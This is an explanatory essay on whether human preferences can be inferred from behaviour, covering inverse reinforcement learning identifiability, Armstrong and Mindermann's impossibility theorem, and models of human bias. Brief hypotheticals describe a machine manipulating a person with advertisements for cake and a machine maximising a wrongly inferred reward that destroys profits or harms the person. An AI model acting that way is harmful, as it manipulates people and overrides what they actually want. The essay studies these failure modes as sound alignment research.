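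Now suppose a machine raises the chance of winning to 90%. Under her true rewards, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so she should take it. A machine that had learned the second function, which also fitted everything she had done, would still value the gamble at 0 and choose the safe option, losing her an average of 7 each time.

We can make the change in the odds as small as we like by raising the stakes. If a win is worth 1,000 and a loss −1,000, a gamble with a 51% chance of winning is worth 20. With the two rewards swapped, it is worth −20. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this, using a scale from 0 to 1 for how differently two reward functions rank policies. Whatever behaviour an observer has seen, in any environment with even slightly different transition probabilities, some of the reward functions that fit that behaviour are as far apart as the scale allows. In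 their example, an agent on a slippery grid often slides diagonally when it tries to move right. Moving right is the best choice there under two different reward functions, but once the grid stops being slippery, moving right is better under one and moving left is better under the other.

A utility function for a powerful system has to work under such changes, because the purpose of the system is to change the results of actions. If patients refuse an operation that fails half the time, we can infer that its average value to them is too low, but not how much they value a cure or fear a failure. A machine that could make the operation succeed nine times in ten would need both values. It would also need rewards for outcomes that no human action had ever produced, and redistribution leaves those rewards completely undetermined.

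Watching people choose at other odds would help. In the example, the first person would start to gamble once her chance of winning passed 55%, while the second never would unless the safe option got worse. People already face many different odds in ordinary life, so a theorem about a single fixed environment may make their behaviour seem less informative than it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who choose according to the entropy model and whose rewards depend only on the state and action. For these people, two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a learner can do well in new environments under a weaker condition, without knowing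 the whole reward function.

The same paper proves that rewards are not identifiable when there are exogenous variables, which change in the same way whatever anyone does. Maya may care a lot about sunshine, but her choice of drink doesn't affect the weather, so it doesn't reveal how much she cares. She might reveal it by moving to a sunnier town. If she can't move, a machine that could control the weather would have no evidence of what she wanted it to do.

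Restricting the reward functions under consideration can also reduce the ambiguity. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, winning and losing the gamble cannot carry different rewards, so the example above cannot arise. But potential shaping still causes trouble. Suppose an action leads half the time to the state with a potential of 100. Because the reward cannot depend on the outcome, the extra 90 for arriving there becomes an average of 45 for taking the action. If the probability of reaching that state later rises to 90%, the extra reward stays at 45 but the discounted penalty for leaving the state averages 81, so the action looks worse by 36 than it really is. Skalse and Abate also warn that a restriction helps only if the person's true rewards satisfy it, and people who gamble usually care whether they win.

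Restrictions have worked in simpler settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. An imitation method that mixed the ant's original movements into its learned reward failed completely. A method that learned a potential separately from the reward let the ant develop a new way of crawling. The theoretical guarantee for this second method requires that rewards depend only on the state and that the outcome of every action is certain, which leaves no odds to change.

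### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

So far we have assumed that Maya knows coffee keeps her awake. Without that assumption, drinking it every day could mean that she doesn't mind being tired, or that she doesn't know coffee is the cause. Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field in which they infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust compare this field with IRL. Economists estimate preferences partly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and used the results to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off,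 raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The people in these models make no mistakes. Their choices look random to an economist because they know of influences, such as a passing mood, that the economist cannot see. Under a standard assumption about how these influences vary, the probabilities for a single choice take the same form as in the Boltzmann model. So if Maya picks tea on 80% of afternoons, she may sometimes choose carelessly, or she may make no mistakes and prefer coffee on some days.

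Rawat and Rust ask whether one could work backwards from a person's policy to her rewards, her beliefs about what actions lead to and her discount rate. One cannot do so without further assumptions, because even Maya's simple case has too many unknowns. Her policy consists of two numbers, how often she picks tea when rested and how often when tired. These depend on nine unknowns: four rewards (one for each drink in each state), four beliefs about how likely each drink is to leave her tired in each state, and a discount rate.

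Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. They often take the discount rate as known too. They may also assume either that rewards follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers, or that they already know the reward of one "anchor action" in each state, which lets them calculate all the other rewards exactly. Lee and colleagues (2026) used quitting as the anchor in a study of people who read serialised fiction. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on, and measured the value of each chapter against that. When rewards are known, researchers can instead use the method to infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred what servers believe about their chances with each direction of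 serve.

A wrong anchor can go unnoticed, because the estimated rewards still fit the person's behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Maya this gives −0.22 for tea and −1.61 for coffee, a difference of 1.39, and the model correctly predicts that she drinks tea on 80% of afternoons. But it would still predict 80% if coffee stopped affecting her sleep, even if sleep was her only reason for choosing tea. In the fiction study, zero is a plausible reward for quitting. But for a utility function that covers a whole life, someone would have to name, for every state, an action whose value was known before the learning began, and it is hard to think of such actions.

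Economists don't always need the full reward function. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same whichever of the tied reward functions is correct. A government that wants to predict the effect of one tax can check whether this holds for its prediction. A system that maximises a utility function in every environment it can reach, including ones it creates, would have to check this for each of its plans. Where the tied functions disagreed, it would need evidence beyond the observed behaviour.

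## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

An observer who could watch a perfectly rational person in enough environments would learn almost everything about her rewards. Real people make mistakes, so an observer also has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. Suppose Maya eats a slice of cake at midnight whenever there is cake in the house. She may want the cake, or she may want to stop eating it and fail every time. We could try to find out by watching her for longer or in other situations. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what we could conclude if we already knew everything a person would ever do.

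### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano considers a plan in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences and tries to improve the world accordingly. To isolate one difficulty in this plan, he assumes the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must still find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is still wide open.

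Even if Maya could make only 20 yes-or-no observations in a row, the table would need more than a million rows to cover the possible sequences. Among other things, it records how much she would pay for cake after a bad day and what she would say if asked whether she wanted it. Another experiment or question wouldn't help, because the table already contains the result. The standard for success is also low, since the answer can be approximate and need not be a utility function. Shah, who republished the post in his series, told a reader that the problem is the same as ambitious value learning with unlimited data and computing power.

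Christiano's main reason for pessimism is that people's decisions come from a messy mix of processes that evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce, not from rational choice plus random error. In a narrow task such as driving across town, people are close to rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this holds for designing a city or running a company. He also expects that describing all the ways people fail to pursue their goals rationally would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely.

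A model can predict every slice of cake Maya eats and still be wrong about whether she wants it, so better predictions alone would only let a machine imitate her. Christiano considers asking what the human brain is optimising instead, but he thinks the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what we want to know about Maya. Cognitive science might one day give a better answer, though he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. He still calls learning goals from behaviour a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and wants researchers to work on this weakness early.

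### Splitting behaviour into wants and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved theorems that make a doubt of this kind precise. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function that gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, maps a reward function to a policy. Skalse and Abate call this a behavioural model.

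Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, π, and how the environment works. They also assume that the policy gives exactly one action in each state, mainly for convenience, since a state can include the person's entire history. A pair of planner p and reward R is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, that is, if a person with that planner and those wants would do exactly what this person does.

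"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose there is one state, midnight with cake in the fridge, and Maya either eats the cake or leaves it. She may want the cake, want to avoid it, or not care. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each of these three reward functions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing her eat the cake eliminates 12 pairs but leaves four planners for each reward function. If all 24 pairs were equally likely at first, each reward function still has a probability of one third.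 The result is the same with more states and actions.

This problem differs from the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, where an experimenter could work out a rational person's rewards by changing what her actions lead to. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner already describes what a person would do under every such change, so observing the person in more environments may not help.

In Bayesian terms, the missing piece is the probability of each planner:

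P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The likelihood on the left cannot be calculated without P(p), a judgement of how people are likely to turn wants into actions. One such judgement is that all planners are equally likely, but then the observer learns nothing about what Maya wants. The Boltzmann model with a fixed β puts all the probability on a single planner.

### Wanting cake, avoiding cake and wanting nothing

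Three kinds of pair fit any policy whatsoever, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For Maya they look like this:

| Pair | How she chooses | What she wants | Why she eats cake at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She follows her policy whatever the rewards are | Nothing | It is simply what she does |
| Greedy planner, matching reward | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to eat it |
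| Both signs reversed | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid it and always fails |

A machine that accepted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything for her. With the matching reward, it would assume she wants everything she habitually does, including losing her keys. With the reversed reward, it would try to stop her from eating cake, but also from eating breakfast and looking before she crosses the road.

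Most of us would prefer a fourth explanation, in which Maya enjoys cake, cares more about sleeping well, and gives in when she is tired. This pair of planner and reward also fits her policy, but so does its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the reversed explanation, Maya dislikes cake, dislikes sleeping well even more, and keeps making choices that bring her what she dislikes.

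### How much could a wrong guess cost?

A machine that could not tell which reward function was right might look for a cautious policy that would do reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that caution of this kind can achieve only so much, using a result by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It concerns regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one. For any policy π,

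max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

The reason is again that rewards can be reversed. Suppose that under some reward function the best policy earns 10 in total and the worst earns −10. A policy that earns 4 falls short of the best by 6. If we reverse every reward, the same policy earns −4 and the best earns 10, so it falls short by 14. The two shortfalls always add to 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. A policy that earns 0 falls short by 10 in both cases, and a machine that cannot rule out either reward function cannot guarantee a smaller shortfall.

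Everitt and colleagues considered a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. In their example, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. If it treats this reward as an error and bakes cakes instead, the reward for baking may be the faulty one, and the reward for showering may be correct.

The bound covers the worst case, and the reward functions behind it include some under which Maya wants to be ill. Nobody thinks these are as likely as the ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say the result is unsurprising, since they assumed nothing about the planner. NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted their paper, published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer thought that carrying the regret theorem over from Everitt and colleagues had taken little work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on their other main claim, about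 simplicity.

### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever they generalise. Every sunrise so far fits both the hypothesis that the sun rises daily and the hypothesis that it will stop rising next Tuesday. We reject the second because it adds a needless complication. This preference for simple explanations is called Occam's razor, and researchers usually rely on some form of it to get around results like Theorem 1.

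Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They take any compatible pair and convert it into a degenerate one as follows:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the person's policy.
2. From the policy, build either a planner that always returns it or a reward function that gives 1 for following it.
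3. Add the missing half of the pair, either a reward of zero or a greedy planner.
4. To get the reversed pair, put a minus sign in front of both halves of the greedy one.

Each step needs very little code. A greedy planner, for example, is a loop that checks every action and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the simplest pair that fits Maya's behaviour takes a million bits to program, and the conversion adds at most 100. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The degenerate explanations of Maya are only slightly more complicated than the simplest one, however complicated she is.

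Two minus signs can also turn a program that describes Maya as enjoying cake and giving in when tired into one that describes her as disliking everything she seems to like. Because the two programs are nearly the same length, a preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose the sensible explanation over its reverse.

Other measures of complexity lead to similar trouble. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to recompute what Maya would do for every action it checks. But the indifferent planner runs as quickly as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pair becomes fast if the planner may read the reward function's code, since it can then detect that the reward only describes a policy and follow that policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone,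 doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can describe Maya as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### How much of this is proved?

Theorem 1 and the regret bound are proved unconditionally. The proof of the simplicity claim depends on a condition, and Armstrong and Mindermann support a related further claim only with informal arguments.

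The condition concerns the programming language. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Maya and every other explanation needs a very long program. In that language, Occam's razor would pick the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if the conversions above never add more than c bits, and prove their propositions for such languages. They give good reasons to think that ordinary languages satisfy the condition for a small c, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. This does little to weaken their conclusion, because whoever designed the special language would have to know the right explanation already, and the observations still would not have identified it.

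A more serious gap is that explanations of similar length can differ greatly in probability. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. Programs of 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits are almost equally long, but the shorter one is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. If the sensible explanation of Maya were the shortest, and the shortest degenerate one needed another 100 bits, applying Occam's razor would almost certainly give the right answer. Even reversing the signs might add 10 bits, which would make the sensible explanation about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. The NIPS reviewer raised a related complaint about the draft and asked for an upper limit on the constant.

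So it matters a good deal whether the sensible explanation is also the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer than the shortest one. They can't prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem. They offer three arguments instead.

Their main argument is that a sensible explanation contains a great deal of information about mistakes, because it must imply how far Maya's action falls short of the best one for her in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, since she never errs with an indifferent or greedy planner and errs at every step with the reversed pair. Real biases are much less uniform. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay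 for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that people disagree about what the mistakes are, so an explanation of behaviour depends partly on who gives it. In a study by Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between lotteries, and found that they disagreed about which choices were rational. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

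None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The shortest explanation of someone's behaviour can still contain a lot of information about their mistakes. If Maya's brain stores goals and searches imperfectly for ways to achieve them, a program that describes her goals and her imperfect search could be shorter than any other program that predicts what she does. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. Past failures are also weak evidence, since nobody has tried all the short programs. The reviewer first called the assumption behind the argument strong and unjustified, but found the authors' response convincing.

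The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could describe the universe with a starting condition in which nothing exists and a law that lists every event that ever happens. This degenerate theory is hardly longer than the shortest correct one, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Physicists, however, can start the same experiment in many ways and check whether the same law predicts all the results. To test a planner this way, we would have to give Maya different wants, keep her way of pursuing them fixed, and watch what she did. We can't do this because we only ever see a person's planner combined with that person's own wants.

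Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties for complexity that machine learning researchers use in practice. He still takes it as a sign that such penalties would not be enough. Another NIPS reviewer was less worried, pointing out that current methods perform well even though they do not guarantee the true reward function either. That reply is fair when the aim is to reproduce an expert's performance, since even the degenerate pairs predict the expert perfectly. It is less reassuring if a machine will discard the planner and maximise the reward.

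### Is complete irrationality an empty idea?

The reversed explanations may seem too silly to take seriously. In a comment on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, another post in Shah's series, a reader imagined two business owners, one trying to maximise profit and the other trying to maximise losses but consistently getting it exactly wrong. The reader could not see how anyone would tell them apart, and doubted that there was any real difference. Shah replied that he would not believe the story about the second owner, because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want.

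The difference doesn't show in the owner's behaviour, but it matters once a machine takes over the business and maximises the reward it has inferred. Depending on which reward that is, the machine would either raise the profits or destroy them. We could rule out the second owner by defining wanting something as being disposed to pursue it. That definition is reasonable, but it comes from thinking about the concept of wanting rather than from watching the owner.

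Such a definition would rule out wholly irrational agents but still allow explanations in which the same person wants opposite things. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, so both players show their cards. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confident betting. In this hand, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other, and Alice acts sensibly under both explanations.

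In practice we would watch Alice on other occasions, for instance when she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we already assume a great deal about how people think when we interpret those occasions. They also suggest looking at the procedure she used to decide. A program for Alice that calculates odds from the cards would suggest she wants money, and one that studies Bob's behaviour would suggest she wants Bob, provided we know what the parts of the program stand for.

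Even a complete description of an agent's procedure sometimes does not settle what the agent wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to press a different button. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch acts like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. One commenter objected that biology could decide, because a switch that lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness would have damaged it. But this assumes that an agent's goal is evolutionary fitness, and Armstrong and Mindermann are certain that this is not true of humans.

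Advertising is a mild everyday version of the switch. A machine might show Maya manipulative advertisements for cake, see her buy more of it, and conclude that she likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine counts as overriding a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. We can apply this test only after choosing a planner and a reward function for her. With the greedy pair, she never has regret, whatever the advertisements make her do, so nothing would count as manipulation.

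### Normative assumptions

People can tell what others want, usually without effort. If Maya's flatmate finds her at the fridge at midnight, looking guilty, he doesn't consider the possibility that she hates everything she does. Anyone who argues that goals cannot be inferred has to explain how he can tell what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorems apply to people as much as to machines. If people often agree about each other's goals, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, cover both which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Shah similarly suggests that we may be born with priors that connect behaviour to preferences. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposed that we use our own minds to simulate other people's,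 which would explain why we find it harder to read people whose brains work very differently from ours.

I think "must" is too strong for part of this answer. Theorem 1 shows that the flatmate needs some prior over planners, but the claim that he needs more than a preference for simplicity depends on the unproved conjecture about sensible explanations. His success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we check our guesses about other people mostly against what they later do and say, and against what third parties think. If everyone shared a wrong assumption, these checks could fail to reveal it.

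Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here, behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be. The comparison is inexact, since whether Maya wants cake sounds like a question of fact about her. It fits mistakes better, because calling the midnight slice a mistake means she failed to meet a standard, and a record of what she did does not contain that standard. The economists whose work Rawat and Rust review also need a standard, and they get one by assuming that people do not make mistakes.

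People disagree about how many such assumptions would be enough. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious ones would do. He gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. If we assume that a person's rewards should usually favour what he does over the alternatives, this episode counts against both the reversed and the indifferent explanations. The commenter also sketched a scoring rule, which gave credit to pairs that predicted behaviour and to reward functions that favoured the actions people took, and penalised complexity.

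Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to exclude. Stating that people have preferences, and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, excludes all the degenerate pairs. But he expected a vast number of other wrong explanations to remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and thought that anyone who added enough assumptions to exclude them all would practically have written out the right answer by hand. The reader replied that a good test excludes large groups of explanations at once. Neither had a complete list of assumptions to test. Another commenter, who wanted to require a simple reward function and an effective planner, noticed that this combination tends to pick out things people want only as a means to something else.

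Even an assumption that sounds harmless, such as that people are good at getting what they want, can mislead. Shah asked how anyone would make this assumption precise. Human actions may be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, in ways we don't yet understand. A machine that assumed people do better than chance might then conclude that they want that future.

Shah suggests giving machines several assumptions, including that regret is bad. This one seems to work well for Maya. If she regrets the cake every morning, the machine infers that eating it was a mistake and might offer to stop buying it. But some people feel guilty about every pleasure, including those they would be worse off without. Their regret is mistaken, and a machine with the same assumption and the same kind of evidence would take away things they were right to enjoy.

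## How accurate must the model of human error be?

Even if people agreed on enough normative assumptions to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, the behavioural model they accepted would still be a simplification. A model is misspecified when it excludes the true relation between what people want and what they do. Every model of human behaviour is probably misspecified to some extent, so we need to know whether small errors in the model lead to small or large errors in the inferred rewards.

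### Misread actions, beliefs and plans

A machine that is wrong about what someone can do may mistake an inability for a choice. If it doesn't know that Maya can't swim, it might see that she never goes into the sea and conclude that she hates water. Steinhardt and Evans give examples of a similar problem with beliefs. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes he knew this infers that he wanted a walk rather than a drink. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

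Some models account for people's limited information, but forgetting is hard to fit into them because people forget some things and not others. A machine that sees someone repeatedly forget his passwords might infer that he likes resetting them.

Procrastination is another source of error, and Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case of it. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The observer knows how working and relaxing affect her utility and tries to infer R. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing, but Alice does it on the ninth day.

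The simulation compared two behavioural models. The first assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random errors, and estimated how often she made them. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k measures impatience. Such discounting can explain why someone keeps putting off work that she cares about. Suppose k is 1 and Alice will receive a reward of 2.5 the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison. On the last day she can only choose between 0.25 and nothing, so she works.

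After Alice had relaxed for six days, the first model gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task (that R was smaller than the cost of the work). When she finished it on the last day, the estimate of R only returned to roughly its starting point, because the model now fit her whole record as random error. The second model never gave a high probability that she did not care. Steinhardt and Evans expect the difference between the models to grow with a longer deadline.

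Alice is fictional, so the simulation shows that this error can happen but not how often. The second model succeeded because its designers already suspected the right bias. If Alice had been waiting for inspiration or for a colleague's comments, they would have needed a different model.

### Better predictions can favour the wrong goal

A machine may not notice that its model of a person is wrong, because a wrong model can still predict behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but if it wrongly predicts two days off, it gets only 98%. A system that picked the more accurate model would then pick the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

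One could object that people who work towards a goal behave differently from people who enjoy the work. For example, they might skip the parts that don't count towards the goal, and a model that includes the goal would predict this. Steinhardt and Evans think the objection is reasonable, but they caution that language research produced a different result. Researchers built models around the tree-like sentence structure described by linguistic theory, but these predicted text worse than models that used only the previous few words. Much larger neural networks, with no grammatical trees built in, have since outperformed both. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a system could give extra weight to predictions closely tied to the goal, such as what the person does on day 100. However, choosing those predictions would require some idea of the goal.

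Most available data also consist of short records of many people rather than long records of a few. Opinion polls that survey different people each time have the same limitation. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away from her. Similarly, two people who do different things on the same day may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. In a note on Steinhardt and Evans's post, Shah pointed out that a complete record of what each person would do in every situation would remove this problem. Such a record would still not correct a wrong behavioural model.

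### Adding known biases to the model

The most direct remedy is to build people's mistakes into the model. Skalse and Abate describe several attempts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) studied IRL for people whose discounting is approximately hyperbolic, and Singh and colleagues (2018) studied it for risk-sensitive people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tried many models from behavioural psychology. Their experiments confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

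*Irrationality can help reward inference* is the title of an earlier paper by the same three researchers. An example from Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, shows how this could be true. A woman can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. She can then exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home. If she exercises, she later gets a reward of 30. She discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

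Suppose an observer knows the costs and how she discounts, but not the size of the benefit. Buying the membership shows the benefit is more than 27, and going home instead of exercising shows it is less than 32. If she had bought the membership and exercised, the observer would have learned only that the benefit was at least 32. Her inconsistency therefore gives a more precise estimate, provided the observer has the right model of it. An observer who assumed she was rational might conclude that she liked owning a membership for its own sake.

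Knowing that she discounts hyperbolically is not enough, because people might deal with their changing preferences in different ways. Skalse and Abate call this woman "naïve" because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and never buys the membership, while a "resolute" person buys it and sticks to her original plan. When someone doesn't buy a membership, its benefit to her is below 27 if she is naïve or resolute, but could be anything up to 32 if she is sophisticated. Skalse and Abate do not try to determine which type best describes real people.

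### When even the right model is not enough

Now suppose that the observer doesn't know the costs either. A second woman gets 1 from owning a membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets no benefit afterwards. If both women are naïve, discount in the same way and make Boltzmann errors with β = 1, each buys a membership 73% of the time and, once she has it, exercises 27% of the time. Even an observer who knew exactly how they discount and make mistakes could never tell them apart by watching them in this environment.

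A machine meant to correct the two women's impatience would have to tell the women apart. Without discounting, the first woman gains 13 from buying a membership and exercising, so the machine should help her exercise. The second gains 1 from buying a membership and going home, but nothing from buying one and exercising, so the machine should leave her alone.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. In almost every environment that ends within a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under ordinary exponential discounting. The only exception is a machine whose discount rate equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present, which is 1/2 for the two women. The theorem assumes that the observer's behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate leave the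 effects of a wrong discount function in this setting to later work.

This is a serious difficulty for ambitious value learning, since one obvious way a machine might do better than people is by overcoming their impatience. But the theorem is about what we can learn from one environment. We might be able to distinguish the two women by seeing how they respond to an offer of a free membership, or of the same benefits without the exercise.

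### Learning the biases from data

A machine could try to learn people's biases instead of being given a list of them in advance. The impossibility theorem applies if it learns the biases and the rewards together from a single record of behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the behavioural model and the rewards in two separate steps. Skalse and Abate say Shah's team concluded that this approach had significant practical difficulties.

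We could separate the steps by starting with people whose goals we already know, like the tennis players mentioned earlier, and learning what mistakes they make. We could then use that model of their mistakes to interpret what they do elsewhere. This works only if people make similar mistakes in both settings. Someone who plans a point well may be bad at planning a career, and we can't check this without knowing what she wants from her career.

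### Which errors do the standard models allow for?

Since nobody can list every human error, it would help to know which ones an observer can safely ignore. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for the most common behavioural models. They suppose that a person with rewards R₂ behaves according to some rule g, while the observer assumes a different rule f. The observer finds rewards R₁ that would explain the behaviour if f were right, so that

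f(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the assumed model to be robust to the error, R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent whenever this equation holds. The model must also be able to explain any behaviour that g can produce, and it must yield an equivalent reward function when there is no error. Skalse and Abate use a weaker standard of equivalence, which requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and a stronger one, which requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

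| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β, if β is the same for all choices |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

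The Boltzmann model can meet the weaker standard as long as Maya's most frequent choice in every situation is the best one. The observer doesn't need to know how often she errs or whether she makes big mistakes less often than small ones. But the model will give the wrong answer when people usually choose the wrong thing, for example if Maya eats cake on most nights but would be better off leaving it. The same applies to Alice, who relaxed on eight days out of nine.

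A model of human error that gets only the best policy right can also lead to bad trade-offs. Suppose Maya is ten times as careful in financial decisions as in health decisions, so β is 10 for money and 1 for health. A health decision is worth 2 to her and a financial one is worth 1. If the observer assumes that β is 1 for both, it infers values of 2 for health and 10 for money. It still knows the best choice in each decision, but a machine that uses these values and can secure only one of the two will protect her money at the expense of her health.

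None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model whose predicted choices stay the same when the reward function is changed by potential shaping or redistribution. They expect most natural models to have this weakness. The only exception for the discount rate is again an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

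The reason is the same as for a machine that discounts future rewards at a different rate from the person it learns from. Potential shaping adds gains and losses that cancel out only at the person's own discount rate, and an observer who assumes another rate cannot detect them.

### How much difference does a small error make?

The 2023 results concern exact equivalence, so they treat a trivial difference between two reward functions the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expected that if the assumed discount rate was nearly right, the best policies would be similar to the correct ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tested this idea and found that it isn't guaranteed to hold.

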